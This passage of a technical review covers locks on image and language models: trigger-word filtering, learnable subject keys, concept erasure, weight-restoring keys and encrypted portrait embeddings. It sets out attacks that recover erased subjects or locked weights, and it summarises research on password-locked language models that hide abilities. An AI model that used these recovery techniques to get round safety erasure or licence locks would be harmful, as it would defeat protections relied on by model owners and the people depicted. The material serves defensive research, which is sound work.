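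A provider can defend against this by filtering the customer's text before adding its own words. *StruQ* (2024) describes such a filter for language models, which repeatedly removes reserved markers until none are left. One pass may not be enough, because deleting a reserved word such as KEY from KEKEYY leaves another KEY behind. The provider can also convert the customer's text into tokens separately, with a setting that splits reserved words into ordinary pieces, and then put the real reserved tokens in front.

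As another precaution, the provider can replace the published trigger words with long random strings. This requires no retraining, because the networks receive only token numbers. The trigger would then work as a password stored only on the server. Renaming wouldn't protect a stolen copy of the model, because the tokenizer's files list every word.

If reserved words do get through, the seller can lose sales, and an attacker can also write another customer's user number so that the watermark identifies that customer as the person who ordered the picture. Shi and colleagues consider watermark removal but not forgery.

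Since the server checks the customer's tier before it writes the prompt, it could instead generate every picture normally and blur the trial user's copy with ordinary software. The trial user would see much the same preview, and typing reserved words would have no effect. The built-in control does have one advantage if a software error makes the server skip the account check. The server then adds nothing to the prompt and the customer gets a black picture, whereas a service that blurs pictures afterwards might send a sharp one.

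## Passwords that unlock particular subjects

A subject lock restricts what a model draws, whereas the three-grade decoder changes how well it draws. Everyone can use the model at full quality for other subjects, but only users who supply a key can generate a chosen person, style or kind of content. For example, a film studio could publish a model that draws its cartoon characters only for licensed toy makers.

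A provider can restrict subjects on its own server with an account-based content filter, so a subject lock built into the model matters mainly once other people have the model's files.

### Why restrict the subject

A subject lock blocks only the restricted subject for people without the key. Lowering picture quality would spoil every harmless picture as well, and a blurred picture can still do harm. With a subject lock, the provider can also grant the key for a reason connected to the harm, such as the consent of the person in the picture, instead of selling it with a subscription.

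A lock on a subject helps only when the harm comes from a subject it can single out. A faked photograph of a flooded street shows only a street and water, and no sensible lock would cover either. The boundaries of a subject are also unclear. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* whether a model that can no longer imitate Van Gogh should also lose the related style of Edvard Munch. They find that current methods can't control this precisely.

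### A key inside the attention layers

Bui, Doan and colleagues introduced the main design of this kind in *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts* (2024). Their design is the only scheme that Shi and colleagues list at the conditioning stage in *Beyond Semantic Prompts*.

The key is a list of vectors that have the same length as the text embeddings but don't correspond to any words. It enters the denoising network through cross-attention, which normally computes its keys and values from the text embeddings C alone. A user with the secret key P appends it to the text first:

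K = W_k · [C, P]

V = W_v · [C, P]

Each position in the latent then divides its attention between the words and the secret vectors. Without P, the layer attends only to the text, as in an ordinary model. Bui and colleagues insert the key only in the network's middle block, which has a single cross-attention layer. Inserting it in every cross-attention layer hid the chosen objects in 99.7% of pictures instead of 98.8%, but reduced the share of correct pictures of other objects from 82% to 59%.

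Training alternates between two steps. In one, the network stays fixed and gradient descent adjusts the key until the locked network, given the subject's name and the key, predicts the same noise as the original network does for the name alone. The key must also stay within a set distance of the subject's text embedding. In the other step, the key stays fixed and training adjusts the network to reduce

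‖ê_locked(c) − ê_original(n)‖² + λ · ‖ê_locked(c, P) − ê_original(c)‖²

Here c is the name of the subject, n is neutral text such as "a photo", and each ê is a noise prediction. The first term makes the locked network treat "cassette player" as if the user had typed "a photo". The second trains it to keep drawing a cassette player when the key is present.

The constant λ sets the trade-off between hiding some objects and keeping others. With λ at 0.01, the hidden object was missing from a recognition network's top five guesses for 96.8% of pictures. This figure fell to 80.6% at 1 and about 40% at 10. Bui and colleagues chose a λ of 0.1.

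Each subject gets its own key, so an owner could license one cartoon character without the others. But the key is too long to remember or type. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents every prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, and one of the tested key sizes is ten times as long. A key of that size has 591,360 numbers and takes up about 1.2 megabytes at two bytes per number.

### How well the key hides and restores

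For the main test, Bui and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten easily recognised kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and cassette players. They hid five at a time, repeated this with four different sets of five, and generated 500 pictures of each object. The percentages below show how often the recognition network's top prediction matched the object in the prompt.

| Pictures | Original model | Locked, with a list of objects to keep | Locked, without a list |
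|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects, no key | 78.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Hidden objects, with key | Not applicable | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| The other five objects | 78.0% | 75.3% | 26.6% |

With the key, the model draws the hidden objects almost as often as the original model does (95.3% versus 97.6% when the test allows five guesses).

The last column shows that hiding five objects ruined most pictures of the other five unless the training also received a list of what to keep. The good result of 75.3% applies only to objects on that list. An owner can't list everything a general image model can draw, and the result doesn't show what happens to the rest.

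A hidden object still appears in 0.8% of pictures. If every attempt had that chance of success, a user without the key would have a 95% chance of at least one success within 373 attempts, or about an hour at ten seconds each. This estimate assumes that the user just keeps generating pictures, without using any attack. Some of the 0.8% may be mistakes by the recognition network.

The tests on harmful content and artistic styles measure how well the method hides a subject, but not how well the password restores it. In one test, the team used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce sexual, violent or racist pictures, and ran a nudity detector at its most sensitive setting. The share of pictures with any exposed body part, including feet, fell from 16.7% (about 785 pictures) to 3.95% (about 186). Two earlier methods that try to permanently remove nudity left 5.3% and 6.9%.

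To test styles, they hid four artists and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its full prompt, which named both the artist and the scene. The average score was 21.2, compared with about 30 to 35 for the original model on the same four artists. A drop this large suggests that the scene suffers too, so someone who asks for a bridge in a hidden artist's style may get neither the style nor a recognisable bridge.

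Bui and colleagues report no test with a wrong key and no attempt to break the lock. Near-miss keys are a particular concern because the owner finds the key by gradient descent, which follows small improvements. Keys close to the right one must therefore partly work, at least along the path the training took. An attacker with the weights could follow a similar path, using pictures of the subject as a guide. The key-finding step builds on textual inversion, a technique for learning an embedding from a few example pictures. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes the same technique as a way of recovering subjects that a model's maker has tried to erase.

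### Absent or suppressed

Searching for a key is useless if the locked files contain no knowledge of cassette players. If the knowledge is there but the model doesn't use it, somebody may find another way to reach it.

Bui and colleagues write that training their lock transfers knowledge of the subject into the key, but they also conclude that the knowledge "remains intact within the sanitized model". If the knowledge is in the key, the owner's published files are safe while the key stays secret, but if it is still in the model, those files already contain most of what an attacker wants.

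Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer a useful way to separate the two cases. They say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a language model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability to translate.

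The 1.2-megabyte key may retrieve knowledge of the subject that is still in the model's weights, or it may supply that knowledge itself. The key could hold several compressed photographs, so its size doesn't settle the matter. A much smaller key that restored the subject equally well would suggest that the knowledge is in the weights. Bui and colleagues tested keys from one to 200 times the length of the prompt, and even the shortest hid objects in 98.6% of pictures. For these sizes, however, they report only hiding and preservation, not recovery.

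### An earlier test on language models

Greenblatt and colleagues built password locks to study a different problem. A developer who tests a language model for dangerous abilities may miss one that the model has but doesn't show. To learn whether further training would reveal it, they hid abilities on purpose. They trained each model on two kinds of example:

- With the password in the prompt, the model learned to give the answer of a strong model.
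- Without the password, it learned to give the answer of a much weaker one.

In one programming experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate one with 1 billion unless the password was present. They then tried to restore its full ability without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the locked model's hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. When no good examples were available, rewarding correct answers often worked too, as long as the locked model sometimes produced one on its own.

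In one experiment, each field of knowledge had its own password, but training the model on examples from one field usually unlocked the others too. If image models behave the same way, an attacker who recovers one of a studio's hidden characters might recover several.

The team had added these locks to finished models, which might have made the locks shallow. They therefore trained some very small models, with 18 million parameters, that had the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

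These results come from language models, mostly ones from 2023 and 2024 with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to build locks that resist attack. But one example can't teach a model to program, so the locked model must already have had the ability. It is harder to show that an image model could already depict a subject, because many image models can learn a new one from a few photographs.

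### Whether erased subjects come back

There is much more evidence on concept erasure than on password locks. Erasure methods don't need to preserve a way to restore the subject, so their results show roughly how well a subject can be hidden when the task is easier.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the model avoids drawing the subject when the prompt names it, but is still able to. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to draw the subject whatever the input. They erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then looked for traces of the erased subjects. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the subject in the pictures, compared with about 78% for the unedited model.

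| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned input (textual inversion) | Extra noise during generation | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

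All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts, but models altered by the first three still draw the erased subject in more than half of the pictures when given a learned input. These three methods mainly change the layers that connect text to picture, so what the rest of the network has learned stays in place.

The learned input doesn't seem to have simply taught the model the subject again, because the same technique almost never worked on the model trained with gradient ascent, which directly lowers the chance of drawing the subject. If the learned input supplied the object's whole appearance, it should have worked there too. This suggests that UCE and ESD-x mostly suppress knowledge of the subject, though the comparison is imperfect because the gradient ascent model also draws unrelated subjects much less reliably.

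The three methods that best resisted the learned input badly damaged the model's ability to generate unrelated subjects, getting only 52% to 60% of them right. Even these methods did not fully remove the erased subjects. The task-vector model could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. When the original model did the first 10 of 50 generation steps and the STEREO model finished the picture, the erased subject appeared 21% of the time. An attacker wouldn't use this approach on a lock, because it requires the unlocked original, but it shows that some of the knowledge survived.

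The lock by Bui and colleagues is probably one of the weaker methods. They write that its hiding term follows earlier erasure work, including ESD, and their second term trains the network to remain able to draw the subject. The lock is therefore probably at least as easy to reverse as ESD, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Further training can also bring subjects back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that ordinary personalisation, such as teaching a model about one's own dog or product, can restore erased subjects, and that erasure often leaves the underlying representations largely intact. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on only 50 images restored golf balls to one ESD-u model. In the same study, Van Gogh's style did not return to an ESD-x model. The table would suggest the opposite, since ESD-x resisted learned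 inputs less well than ESD-u. The difficulty of recovering a subject therefore depends on both the subject and the attack, so an owner can't rely on a test of one subject to predict the result for another.

Newer methods may do better. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) erases a subject using many varied descriptions instead of one keyword, and claims that this makes people, characters, styles and nudity much harder to recover. The only evidence so far comes from its designers' own tests.

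Another way to judge these defences is by how long they delay an attacker. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) reports that one recovery method takes about 1.1 hours of training per erased model on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The paper's other methods take between two minutes and 1.2 hours. If these methods succeed against a model, the delay would be a matter of hours rather than the 20 years in Creţu and colleagues' example.

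All of these attacks except persistent prompting require more access than an ordinary account provides. A subject lock is therefore much stronger when the model runs on a provider's server, although it is also least needed there.

### Keeping the subject in a separate file

An owner can try to move the knowledge of a subject out of the published files. *©Plug-in Authorization for Human Copyright Protection in Text-to-Image Model* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for artists and owners of cartoon characters. The key is a plug-in, a small file of changes to the attention weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The provider would charge for each use of a plug-in and pay the artist.

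To extract Picasso's style, they first train the plug-in to make the model paint like Picasso when the prompt says only "the painting of a building". The plug-in A now contains the weight changes that add the style. Subtracting it from the original weights w should push the model away from the style:

published model = w − A

This also damages ordinary paintings of buildings, so the researchers continue training A on pictures without the style until w − A produces those paintings well again. A licensed user adds the plug-in and recovers the original model exactly, since (w − A) + A = w. Bui and colleagues' key only approximates the original model's output.

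Zhou and colleagues measure how much the model's pictures change with the kernel inception distance, a metric related to FID. It should be high for the extracted style and low for other styles. Multiplied by 1,000, it was 187 for the extracted style and 32 for the others. An earlier erasure method scored 42 and 12, so the plug-in method removed more of the style but also changed the other styles more. Its advantage was clearer with cartoon characters, where it scored 131 and 17 and the earlier method scored 50 and 15. Zhou and colleagues haven't studied how much a large number of extractions degrades the model.

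A model may retain a style even after the plug-in is subtracted. Lu and colleagues tested a similar method, task vectors, which trains a model towards a subject and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The edited model resisted most attempts to recover what had been removed, but it could still complete a Van Gogh painting and it lost some unrelated subjects. The plug-in's second round of training might reduce that loss, though it could also bring back part of the style.

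A cleaner approach is to leave the restricted subject out from the beginning. In their survey of intellectual property protection, Shi and colleagues describe compositional training, in which the owner trains separate diffusion components on separate collections of pictures and combines them when generating. An owner could publish the general component and give the one trained on the studio's characters only to licensees. How well this works depends on how thoroughly the owner kept the characters out of the published component's training pictures. The owner must also plan the split before training, and anyone who obtains a leaked copy of the restricted component can still use it to generate the characters.

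Even if a model lacks a subject, somebody can still teach it that subject. The subject's absence protects most when good pictures of it are scarce, as with an unannounced product. A famous painter or politician appears in thousands of pictures online, so somebody can quickly train a published model to depict them, even if its original training data didn't include them.

### Passwords in the text encoder

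A designer could also put the password in the prompt. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) showed that an altered text encoder can respond to hidden triggers, including emojis, while still handling ordinary prompts. One encoder had 32 triggers. The paper also describes a safety version that removes nudity. *Buster* (2024) similarly uses the harmful meaning of a prompt as the trigger.

Both safety designs restrict everyone. A subject lock needs the opposite, a trigger that lifts a restriction. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, use a text prompt as a key in this way, but it unlocks a whole model instead of one subject. Combining the two ideas would give an encoder E′ that follows three rules, where E is the original encoder:

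| Prompt | Embeddings from the locked encoder |
|---|---|
| A restricted subject | E′(s) = E(n), those of a neutral phrase |
| The password and a restricted subject | E′(w + s) = E(s), the normal ones |
| Anything else | E′(x) = E(x), the normal ones |

The third rule lets the owner leave the denoising network unchanged, but it makes the lock easy to remove. The network still works with the original encoder's embeddings, and the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 is public. An attacker can load the public copy and prompt for the restricted subject without the password, much as a PCDiff attacker can load the public decoder. The designs by Bui and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because they change the denoising network.

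Training the encoder and the denoising network together can keep the public encoder from working as a replacement, but only if the network comes to depend on embeddings that the public encoder doesn't produce. The joint training in *Beyond Semantic Prompts* doesn't create that dependence, because only the reserved words get new embeddings. With the public encoder, the reserved words would lose their meaning and the customer's number would disappear from the picture, but "a red fox in snow" should still produce a fox.

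An owner could go further and scramble every embedding, then train the denoising network to work only with the scrambled ones. Embeddings from the public encoder would then produce nonsense images. However, an attacker who has the locked encoder can run the same harmless captions through both encoders and learn to translate between them. If the scrambling were linear, a few hundred captions would probably be enough, because 768 independent vectors determine it. More complicated scrambling would need more captions, but the attacker can produce as many as they like.

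Once the translation works, the denoising network receives the right embedding for the restricted subject and will draw it if it still can. Joint training therefore protects the subject only if it also changes what the network can draw.

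## Keys that restore altered weights

An owner can also alter a small fraction of a model's weights before distributing it and give licensees the correct values separately. Anyone can load the altered files, but the model fails until the user restores the correct values. The key is therefore part of the model itself, often millions of numbers long, and it restores all of the model's abilities rather than access to a single subject.

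The two most detailed designs, both from 2025, have been tested only on models that classify pictures or process text, so neither has results for image generators.

### Encrypting the whole file

While a model is only in storage, encrypting its file protects it better than altering some of its weights. A thief who copies an encrypted file without the key has nothing to repair or retrain, but could still read most of the weights in a partly altered model.

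Encryption protects the weights only until the model runs, when the software has to decrypt them into memory and anyone who controls the computer can copy them. In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add that decryption slows the model down and exposes it to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer work on encrypted weights directly, but they consider it far too slow for practical use.

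Another option is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the rest of the computer can't read. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that Google runs models such as Gemini in these environments on its own chips. Smaller devices typically have only about 10 megabytes of secure memory for trusted applications.

A weight-restoring lock is a compromise in which the owner keeps only the key in secure memory and leaves the rest of the model in ordinary memory. Anyone who copies the ordinary memory gets a model that doesn't work.

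### Removing the heaviest neurons

Wang and colleagues call their method AdaLoc. It locks a finished model without any retraining or training data:

1. For each neuron or filter in a layer, the owner adds up the absolute values of its weights.
2. The owner selects the 5% with the highest totals. The positions of their weights form a set S.
3. The owner records each position i in S with its value v_i. These pairs are the key, {(i, v_i)}.
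4. The owner sets all the weights in S to zero and distributes the result.
5. A licensed user writes each v_i back to position i.

Large weights are a good choice for S, the set of weights whose values form the key, because removing them damages the model most. They also tend to change most during fine-tuning, so the owner can adapt the model to a new task by training only the weights in S and freezing the rest. The new values become the new key, and customers don't need to download the rest of the model again.

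Wang and colleagues compared AdaLoc with three earlier weight locks, AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker. They locked an image classifier on one task, then fine-tuned it for others. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Lock | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| NNSplitter | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| CoreLocker | 87.4% | 76.3% |
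| AdaLoc | 88.9% | 1.0% |

Random guessing would score 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, and it largely overwrote the earlier locks. AdaLoc's lock survived because the owner changed only the key.

Training so few weights sometimes reduces accuracy. In the main test on pictures, AdaLoc came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning or beat it. But on TweetEval, a test of sentiment in tweets, one language model scored 66.2% with AdaLoc and 74.5% with full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the two methods are indistinguishable on every model they tested.

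They also give a mathematical argument for why removing the key disables a model. It treats the weights as random numbers with a mean of zero. Deleting the largest fraction α of them leaves a layer with at most 1 − α of its variance, so over L layers the main term in their limit on the output's variance shrinks to

(1 − α)^L

of its former size. With α = 0.05 and 20 layers, that is about 0.36. However, a classifier chooses the class with the highest output, and its choice stays the same if all the outputs shrink equally. The evidence that the lock works therefore comes from the experiments, not from this argument.

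### A shuffle inside the chip

LLA puts its key in an accelerator, a chip built for neural network calculations. Li and colleagues designed LLA for transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward network, which expands a list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number, and compresses the list again. LLA locks the feed-forward network of a single block.

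Picking neurons at random would do little harm, because large models tolerate a lot of damage. Li and colleagues instead look for outliers, a few features whose values are far larger than the rest and which matter much more to the result. They run random inputs through the model and find the first block in which outliers appear. An output feature counts as an outlier if its average size is more than five times the mean. They then score each neuron j as

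s_j = u_j · Σ |D_ji|

where u_j is the neuron's average size, D_ji is the weight that connects it to feature i, and the sum covers only the outlier features. LLA protects the neurons with the highest scores.

Normally the block computes y = h · D, where h holds the neurons' values and D the weights that compress them. The locked version computes

y = h · R · K · D′, with D′ = Kᵀ · Rᵀ · D

In LLA, the matrix R mixes the protected values so that each matters about equally, and the matrix K shuffles them within small groups, usually of 16. Multiplying either matrix by its transpose cancels it, so the correct shuffle gives the normal result. The distributed files contain R and D′, and the chip supplies K from a key in tamper-proof memory. Unlike AdaLoc, LLA never puts the original weights back into memory.

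The chip shuffles the values with a network of switches, each of which either passes two signals straight through or swaps them. One key bit controls each switch. A group of 16 neurons needs 56 switches, or 3.5 bits per neuron, so protecting 2,048 neurons takes 7,168 bits. The shuffling adds less than 0.1% to the model's calculations.

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Wrong keys made all four unusable. They then tested two attacks, assuming that the attacker has all the distributed weights and can compare the locked model's answers with those of a working copy. One attack improved candidate keys through random changes and selection. The other used gradient descent and always did better.

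The gradient attack returned at most 86% of the neurons to their original positions when LLA protected 256 of them, and at most 38% when it protected 8,192. Random guessing would place only about 6% correctly in groups of 16, so the attack revealed a good deal about even the larger key. Each attack ran for no more than two hours on a workstation with one graphics card. A longer attack might recover more, and these results provide little evidence about whether the lock could resist attack for years.

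The mixing and shuffling seem to help. When Li and colleagues replaced the shuffle with a simpler lock that flips the signs of values, the gradient attack recovered the entire key for one model under several settings. Without the mixing step, some wrong keys still gave fairly good results because they left most of the important neurons in place.

Newer image generators such as FLUX.1 Kontext are also transformers, so LLA might work on them if they have similar outliers. Li and colleagues report that LLA is less effective on very small models that lack prominent outliers.

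### ModelLock and FMLock

Shi and colleagues list three model locks in their survey of visual generators: PCDiff, ModelLock and FMLock. They write that ModelLock produces degraded generations without the right key. But the models that Gao and colleagues locked with it recognise pictures rather than generate them, and output class labels, boxes around objects, and outlines.

ModelLock locks a classifier and uses a diffusion model only to prepare the inputs. The owner slightly repaints 95% of the training pictures with a prompt such as "with oil pastel" and keeps their correct labels. The owner leaves the other 5% unchanged but gives them wrong labels. The trained classifier therefore works only on repainted pictures. Across five collections of photographs, its accuracy averaged 5.7% on ordinary pictures and 92.3% on pictures repainted with the secret prompt.

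The prompt by itself is a weak key. When Gao and colleagues tried easily guessed prompts on a classifier of pet photographs, accuracy rose to 62.8% on average. It stayed at 6.5% if the owner had also used a LoRA, a small file of weight changes that alters the diffusion model's images. They suggest that owners take this file from a public website, so an attacker could try the popular ones. If ten repainted pictures leaked, prompts generated from them by a vision-language model raised accuracy to 68.5%, or to 37.2% with the LoRA.

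In this form, ModelLock can't protect a generator that works only from text, because there is no input picture to repaint. It might suit a model that edits pictures, but Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

FMLock, by Liu, Jia and Gong, also changes the input. According to Gao and colleagues, its key is a fixed pattern of Gaussian noise that the owner adds to every training sample, so that the model behaves differently when the noise is missing. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues describe a test of FMLock on an image generator. If the pattern is the same for every picture, anyone who obtains one picture both with and without the noise can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

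### An attacker who retrains the model

Someone with AdaLoc's locked files can see which weights are missing, because they are all set to zero. Wang and colleagues accept this and keep only the values secret. They cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. However, an attacker can train new values instead of guessing the old ones.

In tests of this attack with up to 20% of the training pictures, the best retrained models scored 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. Key holders got 92.6% and 88.9% on the same datasets.

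This attack was probably much weaker than it could have been. Twenty percent of the Fashion-MNIST training set is 12,000 pictures, and even a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model, normally gets about 80% right after training on that many. The attacker would have done far better to discard the locked model and train a new one from scratch.

One possible reason is that AdaLoc removes the weights leading both into and out of a neuron. If all of them are zero, gradient descent may have no signal for changing them. An attacker could avoid this problem by replacing the zeros with small random numbers before training. The earlier locks had also failed under ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, and an attacker doesn't have to follow the owner's rule of changing only the key.

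A thief may find it easier to get data for retraining an image generator than for retraining a medical classifier. Suitable medical scans can be hard to find, but noise-prediction training for a general image generator works with almost any captioned pictures, and the web is full of them. Nobody has measured how much computing it would take to repair a generator with 5% of its neurons missing.

An owner could try to alter the weights so that further training converges too slowly to be useful, as Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues do in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, so it makes slow progress in the direction in which the loss curves least. In a simple case where the highest curvature is c times the lowest, cutting the error to a hundredth of its starting value takes about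 4.6 · c steps. Raising c from 1,000 to 1 million raises the number of steps from about 4,600 to 4.6 million. Rosati and colleagues have only early results, and an attacker might be able to reverse the alteration before training.

LLA locks a much smaller part of the model. Li and colleagues argue that retraining around a wrong key could take more computation than training from scratch, but they don't test this. They concede that an attacker with enough computing power could train a new block to imitate the locked one. Deleting the block might also work. They cite a finding that one language model lost little performance when researchers removed a quarter of its layers. But the locked block is the first or second in the stack, and the model may depend on it more than on most others.

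### An attacker who has the public model

Many image models are built by modifying public ones. Shi and colleagues give the example of NovelAI, which based its image generators on Stable Diffusion and later reported a breach involving its software and source code. A thief who steals a locked model of this kind may be able to replace the altered weights with weights from the public original.

If b is the public weights and d is the owner's changes, the finished model is b + d. AdaLoc sets the weights in S to zero, and the attacker replaces them with values from b. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues test an attacker who has b, so what follows is inferred from their formulas.

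If the owner made every change through the key, d is zero outside S and the attacker recovers only the free public model. The owner's work stays safe, but the zeros do not help protect it. The owner could instead sell the changes as an add-on to the public model, like the plug-ins that Zhou and colleagues propose for artists' styles.

If the owner fine-tuned the whole model before locking it, the attacker also gets all the changes outside S. The missing changes inside S may be important, since Wang and colleagues found that the heaviest neurons change most. But the attacker has a nearly complete model and may need only a little more training.

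LLA is more vulnerable to this attacker because its shuffle only changes the order of the rows in Rᵀ · D. An attacker can calculate those rows from the public model and the published R, then match each one to its nearest counterpart in D′. The order of the matches gives K. Fine-tuning would make the matches less exact, but probably not enough to confuse rows within a group of 16. The attacker would not need a working copy or a long search.

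*LoREnc*, by Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, removes the dominant low-rank components of the weights, meaning the largest patterns that a few numbers can describe, and gives authorised users add-ons that restore the missing information. In a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a rank-8 component needs about 2% as many numbers as the full matrix. An attacker with the public original could calculate its largest components and try adding them back. However, the attacker would also have to undo an orthogonal transformation that *LoREnc* uses to disguise the model, the kind of reversible mixing that R performs in LLA.

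### Managing the keys

AdaLoc's key consists of the missing weights, so everyone with the same locked model needs the same key. The owner can encrypt the key separately for each customer, but every customer decrypts the same numbers. For a generator with 7 billion parameters, such as Qwen-Image-2.1, 5% of the weights would take up about 700 megabytes at two bytes per weight. If one customer posted that file online, anyone with a copy of the locked model could unlock it.

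An owner might try removing different neurons for each customer. Wang and colleagues show that AdaLoc still works fairly well when it chooses 5% of the neurons at random from the heaviest 10%, although accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 88.9% to 80.9% for one classifier. But each customer's locked copy would contain weights that other copies lack. Two copies together would be missing only about 2.5% of the neurons, and five copies about 0.3%, so customers who combined their copies could rebuild most of the model without a key.

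With LLA, the owner can easily give each customer a different shuffle, because calculating a new D′ requires no training. This does little to contain a leak, because anyone who learns one key can recover the original weights by calculating D = R · K · D′, then publish an ordinary copy that runs on any chip. Li and colleagues also suggest that one accelerator could serve as a licence for all of an owner's current and future models. If those models all used the same key, a leak would expose the future ones too.

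Revoking a key is difficult once a customer has both the key and the files. Wang and colleagues leave revocation to future work, but suggest changing the key with each update so that an exposed key won't unlock later versions. A former customer wouldn't get the improvements, but could still use the old key to restore the old version in full, since the rest of the model never changes.

A licensed user may not need to keep the key either. If the software writes the missing weights into ordinary memory, the user can save the complete model and run it without the key. Wang and colleagues therefore want the key to stay in a trusted execution environment. But the key takes up 700 megabytes, and they describe 10 megabytes of secure memory as typical. That would hold about 0.07% of the 7 billion weights, far less than the 5% they recommend.

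Even if the key fits in secure memory, storing it there may not be enough to protect the weights. A neuron with 1,000 inputs computes a weighted sum of them. A user who can see the inputs and the sums for 1,000 sufficiently different cases can solve for all 1,000 weights without breaking into the hardware. The owner would therefore also have to disguise the values that pass in and out of the hardware.

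LLA's chip faces a similar risk. A user who could run their own calculation through the switches could send in the numbers 1 to 16 and read the shuffle from the order they came out in. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the chip will not run unauthorised models.

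## A password on a published picture

The owner of a portrait or painting can't choose which generators other people use, so any access control has to be built into the picture itself. Adapter Shield, which Jia and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, alters a portrait slightly before it is published. The portrait still looks like the same person, but a generator that takes it as a reference should draw somebody else. People who have the password can undo the effect.

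Since generators such as IP-Adapter work from the reference picture's embedding instead of its pixels, Bob only has to mislead the image encoder.

### Encrypting the embedding

Bob starts by deciding which wrong embedding the encoder should produce. If E is the embedding of his original portrait and P is the password, two small neural networks do the work:

E_enc = Enc(E, P)

E_dec = Dec(E_enc, P)

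The encryptor Enc turns the embedding into a different one that depends on the password, and the decryptor Dec should recover the original. The two networks have the same layout but separate weights. Each has a self-attention layer, a cross-attention layer that takes in the password, and a fully connected layer. Every image encoder needs its own pair of networks, because different encoders represent the same face with different numbers.

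The password is a vector the same size as the embedding. For a face, that means 512 numbers, so Alice would keep it in a file instead of memorising it.

Jia and colleagues took the idea for their training from face anonymisation. *RiDDLE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained a similar network to replace the face in a photograph with an invented one and to restore the real face for anyone with the password. With Adapter Shield, people still see Bob in the picture, and only the encoder's output should describe somebody else.

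### The five training losses

In each training step, the networks receive one correct password and several random wrong ones. Five losses, all based on cosine similarity, then measure the error in the results.

| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_enc | Similarity between Enc(E, P) and E, for every password | Eva's generator should not get Bob's face |
| L_dec | 1 minus the similarity between Dec(E_enc, P) and E | Alice should get Bob's face back |
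| L_wrg | Similarity between Dec(E_enc, P′) and E, where P′ is a wrong password | A wrong password should not restore Bob's face |
| L_div | Similarity among all the encrypted and wrongly decrypted embeddings | Different passwords should give different results |
| L_div_s | Similarity between different pictures processed with the same password | One password should not make all pictures look alike |

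The total is

L = L_enc + 5 · L_dec + L_wrg + L_div + L_div_s

and the weight of 5 gives priority to Alice's recovery.

The last two losses prevent shortcuts that the other three allow. When Jia and colleagues trained the face networks without them, embeddings encrypted with different passwords had an average similarity of 0.985, so the choice of password hardly mattered. Adding L_div lowered this to about zero, but different faces encrypted with the same password still had a similarity of 0.996. Adding L_div_s lowered that to 0.036.

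A network could produce this pattern by adding the same large, password-dependent vector to every embedding, though this explanation is an inference from the scores. Adding such a vector would be a serious weakness, because anyone who knew the original embedding of one picture could subtract it from the encrypted one to find the vector, then remove that vector from all of Bob's other pictures. L_div_s works less well on paintings, where encrypted pictures that share a password still have a similarity of 0.589.

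### Putting the encrypted embedding into the picture

Bob can't publish an embedding in place of a portrait. He has to find a picture that looks like the portrait but makes the encoder output something close to E_enc. He adds a small change δ to the pixels:

I_pro = I + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε for every colour value

For portraits, ε is 11/255, so each colour value may change by at most 11 on its scale of 0 to 255. For paintings, the limit is 21. Jia and colleagues explain in their supplement that the limit is higher because paintings have longer embeddings, which are harder to steer.

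The software finds δ by gradient descent. It starts with no change, calculates how each pixel affects the encoder's output, moves the pixels a little in the useful direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. To protect against several encoders at once, it minimises

L_mt = Σ (1 − cos(IE_i(I + δ), E_enc,i))

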